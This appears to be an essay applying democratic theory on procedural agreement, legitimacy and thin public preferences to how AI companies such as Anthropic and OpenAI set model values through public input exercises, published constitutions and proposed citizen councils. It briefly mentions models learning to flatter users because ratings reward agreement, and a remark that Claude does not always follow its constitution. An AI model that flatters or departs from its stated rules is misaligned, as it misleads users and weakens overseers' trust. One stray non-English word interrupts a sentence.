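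People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such agreement crucial to writing constitutions. People who disagree about pornography and political donations can still put freedom of speech into a constitution and argue about the details later.

Sunstein gives a good answer to anyone who thinks people must be able to justify a preference before it counts. People can be firmly committed to an agreement even when their reasons for it are shallow. Dennis and his neighbor, for example, both know what a referendum is and definitely want one. But Sunstein's defense doesn't extend to a respondent who says yes to an assembly because it sounds fair, since he may not be committed to it.

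Sunstein's 1995 account emphasizes agreement on particulars, but Prothro and Grigg's survey evidence shows more agreement on principles. The public therefore seems to have the kind of agreement that helps people write a constitution by postponing the hard questions. Someone must eventually decide what the principle requires, and people may disagree about whether that should be a court, a legislature or the voters. If they agreed on the principle only because each expected it to favor their own side, the delay may make the losers angrier.

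### Equal treatment instead of approval

Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano, who write about the philosophy of democracy, base the authority of a procedure on whether it treats people as equals, not on how much people like it. If the town gives everyone an equal vote on the car ban and Dennis loses, he has a reason to accept the result even if he never wanted a referendum. On this view, thin preferences don't threaten step 3, because the loser's reason doesn't come from his earlier agreement.

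In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) applies this idea to courts' power to overrule legislatures. He assumes a society with working courts and elections, whose members take rights seriously but disagree about what those rights are. He argues that it is unclear whether courts or legislatures make better decisions about rights, but that fair process clearly favors legislatures. A citizen who loses in court can ask why a few judges' opinions should count for more than hers, but if she loses in a legislature elected by equal votes, she can't complain that the other side's votes counted for more.

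Christiano's argument starts from the idea that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) explains his further premise that people disagree and have limited understanding, so they need a form of equality that everyone can see. Giving each person an equal say meets that need, but a ruler's private weighing of everyone's interests doesn't, even if it is fair, because his subjects can't check it. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* argues that the same principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, and therefore limits what a democratic majority has the authority to do. His theory can thus explain what is wrong with the Sunday worship amendment, even though everyone had a vote on it.

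A weakness of both theories is that many procedures can claim to treat people as equals. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, asks how Waldron gets from equal respect to majority-rule legislatures. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, and a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat. People also disagree about which procedures are fair. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, summarizes Waldron as holding that political justification can go no further than fair majority procedures, because anything more would fail to respect reasonable disagreement. But if reasonable disagreement rules out basing authority on a theory of rights, it seems to rule out basing authority on a theory of fair procedure too.

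Waldron's conclusion also depends on results being hard to compare. *In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that someone who cares about rights should be willing to accept a less fair process if it protects rights better. Waldron would reply that we don't know whether courts do. This is less convincing in a country where the majority regularly mistreats a minority, although his assumption that people take rights seriously may exclude such countries.

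Shallow preferences still have a use despite these objections. If a referendum and an assembly both treat residents as equals, the town wrongs nobody by choosing either, so it might as well choose the one more people like, even if they prefer it only mildly. But the council should not expect the losers to accept the result just because they have good reason to. Equal treatment can make a decision legitimate by a philosopher's standards, and half the town may still be furious about it.

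### Accountability held in reserve

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would ask even less of the public, since they think people are content to keep their power over officials for when they need it. If this is right, people don't need detailed or active preferences about procedure. Their silence also means more than it would if they had no power, because they could have objected.

But people can object only to things they know about. Someone who has stopped following politics won't notice when a council begins to favor the garage owners, and may also not notice when it makes objecting harder. A public that leaves its power unused therefore depends on warnings from others, such as journalists and opposition parties, who have their own interests. Muhlberger also doubts whether people who give stealth answers want to keep any oversight, so they may not act even if they are warned.

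Even when the reserve power works, silence doesn't show that people approve. Suppose Dennis's town has 20,000 voters, and 1,000 signatures are enough to force a referendum on any council decision. If the council bans cars and nobody forces a vote, we know that fewer than 1,000 people signed a petition. The other 19,000 or more may have liked the decision, not cared about it, or never heard of the petition. The council could learn more by telling every household about the ban and making the petition easy to sign, because silence would then be less likely to come from ignorance or inconvenience.

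## Public approval of processes for setting AI values

People who dislike how a chatbot behaves can complain or switch to another one, but they can't collect signatures to force a vote on its rules, as voters in Dennis's town can. The company that trains the chatbot decides when it should refuse a request, how it should talk about politics and whose instructions it should follow. The procedure for making these decisions is the company's value-setting process. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, have both experimented with involving the public in theirs.

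Researchers who favor seeking public approval often argue that people who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks AI should follow principles that people widely consider fair, and that a fair process is the way to find them. They add that people who disagree about the principles may still be happy with what such a process produces. This is a claim about process preferences, so a company can't test it by asking people only what they want from a chatbot. It would have to ask them who should decide, or ask them to ratify the process or its result.

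### A constitution made from votes

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's employees wrote the list the company was using in 2023. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in technology, then asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another.

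A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organizers invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this filter, participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter probably removed many people who had no opinion about chatbots, so the votes contained fewer nonattitudes, but it also made the sample less like the public. Huang and colleagues thought the bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but the filter was much stricter, since it required people to have discussed generative AI in the past month.

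Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that a model could not be trained to follow, leaving 275.

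One statement the moderators removed would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record, which concerns who may use the technology rather than how a chatbot should answer. They would probably also have removed a demand that the public approve the final rules, because a chatbot can't follow it as an instruction. Even participants with strong preferences about process therefore had little chance to express them.

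Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement:

score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution. The researchers set this cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas, by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95.

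Multiplying the shares is supposed to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. If group B contains a tenth of the participants, a statement supported by everyone in A and 70% of B scores 0.70 and fails, even though 97% of all participants support it. When the groups are equal in size, however, the rule is nearly the same as requiring 85% agreement overall. A statement needs at least that much support to pass, and it always passes with more than about 86%, however unevenly the groups support it.

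A rule like this favors statements that are hard to object to, such as "AI should be respectful". It excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot will have to handle that conflict whether or not its constitution mentions it. Prothro and Grigg found wide agreement on principles but much less on cases, and the rule here kept principles that people agreed on while leaving out a問題 they disputed. Still, the rule didn't create all the agreement, because votes on most of the 275 statements were lopsided before the selection.

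Acquiescence bias may have pushed some statements above the approval threshold. If it adds about ten points, as Krosnick's review suggests, a statement that 75% of people really support could get 85% agreement.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the system being trained learns from those choices. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

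The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less like those of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. If so, the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot instead of one that shared their opinions, which even someone with firm views on an issue such as abortion can reasonably want.

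### What the votes can show

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the population, platform, moderation rules and cutoff, and asked participants for the content. Anthropic's account is unusually open about these choices, but it describes no step in which participants approved them or the finished constitution. The average participant voted on about an eighth of the 275 statements, so hardly anyone could have judged the whole constitution from their own votes.

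Researchers can use the Polis votes to identify some thin preferences about how AI should behave. People without an opinion could press "pass". Researchers could also look for people who agreed with two conflicting statements, but few participants would have seen both. If Polis had shown statements at random, only about 15 of the 1,002 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

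Each person took part once, so the votes can't show whether opinions last. The organizers also didn't tell some participants that their favorite principles would win and others that their favorites would lose. Someone could therefore have voted happily and still rejected the process after seeing the result.

Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. Even if all 1,002 participants had ratified the public constitution, the model trained on it might not have followed it.

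### OpenAI's request for rankings

OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes an earlier attempt at public input, a June 2023 pilot, also with the Collective Intelligence Project, that produced a list of the AI risks Americans most wanted addressed. OpenAI's next large exercise was closer to a test of the Model Spec's rules, although participants never read them.

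In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. OpenAI had chosen prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, people ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Dennis might have ranked four chatbot answers to the question of whether his town should ban cars, with one in favor, one against, one listing arguments and one refusing to answer. His ranking would show how he wanted the chatbot to respond, but not whether he thought OpenAI, parliament or a citizens' assembly should set the rule for its responses.

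OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If that figure is based on pairs of answers, random choices would have agreed about half the time. The rankings reflect one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. Disagreements were most common over politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People might also care who writes the rules on these subjects.

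A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing public preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual prompts could not reveal. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

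OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, though it recognizes that asking them was the only sure way to know whether a proposal matched what they meant. Doing so would have been a small form of ratification, but participants would still have been approving the wording rather than the process.

The written explanations make empty answers somewhat less likely, because explaining a ranking is harder than ticking a box. But Zaller and Feldman's work suggests that people can produce sincere reasons on the spot even if they had no opinion before. The rankings could also have revealed inconsistency across similar prompts, though OpenAI warns that people judged each case in isolation. Someone might want fewer refusals in one conversation and more protection for children in the next without having considered whether the two conflict. OpenAI did not measure whether preferences changed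 over time, and did not vary which side people expected to win.

### Published rules and outside readers in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a crucial part of training. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, according to *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

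These reviewers may have improved the text, but they did not represent the public, and reviewing a document is different from having the power to reject it. Zittrain noted that Anthropic does not claim that its constitution flows from the governed. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude", where "our" refers to the company.

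OpenAI takes a similar position in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says the company is investing in public feedback such as its 2025 exercise. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them.

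Companies have already answered some contested questions on their own, and their answers differ. Microsoft's code of conduct, published in September 2026, rejects the idea that AI has welfare to protect or should have legal personhood. Anthropic's constitution says the company is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. People might disagree about the moral status of AI for as long as they have about that of animals, so an agreed procedure for answering such questions would be useful.

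*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, argues that Anthropic's constitution settles who decides by putting Anthropic above everyone else. It also argues that a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. However, a company that published nothing would have the same power and give its critics less to contest. The document's length seems a weaker test than whether outside examiners will ever have real authority to amend it, a question raised in a Lawfare article.

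Publishing rules also doesn't show that people accept them. Anthropic's constitution runs to 84 pages, and most people who use Claude have probably not read it. Even someone who agreed with every page could be surprised by what the model does. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that Claude doesn't always follow the constitution.

In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) says that AI constitutions might one day go through more official democratic processes. He is speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, but he helped write its constitution, so at least one person who worked on it doesn't seem to regard the present arrangement as the only possible one.

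### Who should decide, and whether the decider could be a machine

Huang and colleagues begin by claiming a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how language models behave. They cite other researchers in support, but no poll of the public. Researchers may well agree on this, but the public could have no view or could want the companies to decide.

People's views on how AI should behave aren't obviously firm either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed written answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI and to describe the traits it should always show and the behavior they didn't want. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of people, and no other value reached 25%. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.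 People also disagreed about safety restrictions, which some described as censorship.

Respondents wrote about 40 words on average, and many may have thought honesty too obvious to mention, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of them were happy with a dishonest chatbot. If they had voted on Polis, almost all of them might have agreed that AI should be truthful. A vote is more useful for learning what people will accept, though an open question is better for learning what they think of without help. Neither method shows who they think should define the truth when sources conflict.

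A useful survey on who should set AI values would name the possible deciders and the power each would have. If a pollster asks Dennis whether "the public" should control AI, he may picture a referendum, a consumer boycott or a law passed by parliament. The pollster could instead ask him whether the company, an elected legislature, a panel of independent experts or a citizens' assembly should make the final decision on whether chatbots may recommend how to vote. She should also offer him "no opinion" as an answer, ask again some months later, and vary what she tells him about the likely decision.

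If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, people who answer that "the public" should set AI values could mainly be expressing distrust of technology executives, whether or not they want to do much of the work themselves. A company could misread that answer as a wish to take part and ask people to spend their free time comparing chatbot responses.

Their theory also raises the possibility that people would let AI systems make political decisions. An AI system has no financial stake in its decisions, so it may look like the disinterested decision maker that people find hard to imagine among politicians. But whoever trains it may have such a stake. If people who give stealth answers like AI rule because they think it is neutral, their support should fall when they learn that a company with a stake in the result chose the system's values. If they like it because it would decide quickly and spare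 them the arguing, their support should fall less.

Support for rule by AI may well be weak, since both Neblo and colleagues and VanderMolen found only weak support for rule by experts. An AI system is less familiar than a panel of experts, so a survey that describes it in one sentence may mostly measure what people imagine.

### A council that would choose the rules

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a real form of ratification. The American government would select 100 citizens at random for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three AI constitutions, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

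The council would choose constitutions from texts submitted by AI companies, by research organizations, and by members of the public who could gather 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would check these texts for missing parts and undue risks. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose the contracts.

Three months of training is a good response to the worry that people have no opinion on the subject, but it gives considered opinions to only 100 people. The rest of the country may still not know that the council exists, so the council's approval would show what some informed citizens accept but very little about whether everyone else accepts their authority. Industry experts would also help write the training materials, so companies could help train the people who judge their constitutions.

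A council of 100 would also differ from the public by chance. If 55% of the public preferred one constitution to another, a majority of 100 randomly chosen people would prefer the other one about 13% of the time. Frazier wants the group to be representative, and choosing members to match the population would reduce this error somewhat.

Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. But they would have new members, so replacing a constitution wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind, just as two polls of different people can't. Questioning former members a year or two after they leave would better show whether their approval lasts.

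Choosing three constitutions instead of one may make losing easier to accept, since someone who dislikes one could prefer a model trained on another. That wouldn't help people who have to deal with whichever model a government office has bought. It also wouldn't show that people support the council for its own sake, since each interest group might favor the council only until it chose a constitution the group opposed.

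### Control at every stage

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the public should influence much more than a list of values. They want people affected by an AI system to have a say at each stage of development, first in whether to build the system for a given use, then in what data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to build and what to train it to do. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to compare ways of giving people that say.

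This would fix a weakness in both companies' exercises, in which the public could vote for a fair chatbot while the developer chose data that made fairness difficult. But the more stages the public controls, the more preferences about process it needs. Someone who can't choose between a council and an assembly may not know what a model architecture is, and probably has no view on who should select one.

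Bachmann and colleagues accept that such details are too technical for most people to decide directly. They suggest that people can still have preferences about what the details affect, such as how much energy a system uses or whether anyone can explain its decisions, while civil society groups and regulators could represent them on the technical questions. This is reasonable, but it shifts much of the control from the public to representatives. Whether people accept that depends on whom they trust to represent them, and surveys suggest people are vague about which institutions deserve that trust.

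Separate votes can also conflict even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a town votes on whether to give a chatbot medical data and whether to let it give personal advice, and the chatbot needs both to give medical advice. A third of the residents want both, a third want only the data, and a third want only the permission. Two thirds approve each one, but two thirds oppose the combination that makes medical advice possible. A pollster who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the residents were confused.

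Somebody also has to decide how much each group's preferences count. Bachmann and colleagues want this decided democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. The town would then need a way to choose the council. If people have only a weak preference about that, the designers of the first procedure will have a lot of power over the later ones. People probably have firmer views on whether to build a system at all, since they can object to face recognition in a school without understanding data labeling. A government with a limited budget for public control could sensibly start with the question of whether to build.

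### Approval of bad values

People can agree on a procedure, follow it faithfully and still choose something terrible. For this reason, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in a workshop paper, *Position*, against training AI to follow combined human preferences. They want AI to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People could adapt an AI system to different values and customs as long as it still met those standards.

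Their argument applies even if public preferences are firm. If most people in a country regard bribery as normal, they may endorse it in a negotiated agreement, however firmly they support the procedure. Cohen makes a similar point with the example of compulsory Sunday worship. Better polling or longer discussion would answer this objection only if it changed what people wanted.

Kazeev and Phan do, however, rely on a gap between what people say they want and how they rate answers. People say they want honest AI, but they often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. AI companies use such ratings in training, so their models can learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan side with what people say, arguing that the floor describes the AI people would want if they thought about it.

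That makes their floor depend partly on public opinion after all. If people mean different things by truthfulness, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found, agreement that AI should be truthful won't settle how a model should answer when experts disagree. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy against facts and forecasts instead of public approval. This works for vaccination rates, but not for deciding what counts as a good result of schooling, about which they accept that people can legitimately disagree.

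The lawfulness requirement has a similar difficulty. Kazeev and Phan value law because it applies predictable rules to everyone, and they don't claim that every law is just. But someone has to make the laws, and in a democracy the losing side is supposed to accept them because of how they were made. The floor therefore doesn't remove the need for a procedure with authority. Weak support for public control also isn't evidence that people want AI researchers to choose the floor instead.

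### What would justify democratic alignment?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people affected by an AI system, rather than experts in ethics, should choose its values. They separate this question from the technical problem of getting the system to follow those values. They consider voting on Polis a possible way to choose values, and Constitutional AI only a way to train a model on them. Experts could just as well write the constitution, on their view.

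Steingrüber and Baum argue that we don't know which values are correct, because reasonable people disagree about ethics and even about whether ethical questions have correct answers. We therefore can't justify an AI system's rules by showing that they are right. A democratic process would offer a political justification instead, that the people affected had a say in the rules.

One possible reason to involve the public is that they would make better decisions. The Condorcet jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Some forms of shallow opinion barely reduce the majority's accuracy. Suppose 70% of 1,001 voters flip a coin, and the other 30% are right 70% of the time. The average voter is right 56% of the time, but the majority is right in more than 99.9% of votes,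 because the coin flips mostly cancel out.

When a question's wording leads most voters toward the same wrong answer, their errors don't cancel out, and asking more voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The theorem also assumes that voters are trying to find the right answer, which isn't true of someone who votes for whichever rule helps his party. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem can be applied to experts as well. If 21 experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Anyone who relies on the theorem also has to assume that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the vote.

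Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the idea that a democratic process prevents illegitimate coercion. This favors democracy over experts only if an AI system's values can coerce its users, that coercion is wrong unless justified, and a democratic process supplies the justification while experts cannot. Each of these claims is disputable. Dennis isn't obviously coerced by a chatbot that won't discuss the car ban, since he can use another one. It is different if his town uses an AI system to decide who gets a disabled parking permit.

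Shallow public approval matters most for whether the process can justify an AI's values. If the justification depends on people's consent, a few minutes on a survey site won't be enough. If it depends on everyone having an equal say, as Waldron and Christiano would argue, inviting 1,002 Americans to take part doesn't give an equal say to a Kenyan who uses the same model.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may both be needed, along with safeguards against monopoly. In one arrangement they mention, the public would supply reasons for a decision, and experts could add reasons or veto some. This suits the public Zaller and Feldman describe, who have many real reasons in mind but haven't settled how to weigh them. Dennis could say that he doesn't want a machine telling his passengers how to vote, but also that he hates it when one refuses to answer him. Someone else would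 then have to decide which reason counts for more, and he may care a good deal who that person is once he sees the decision.
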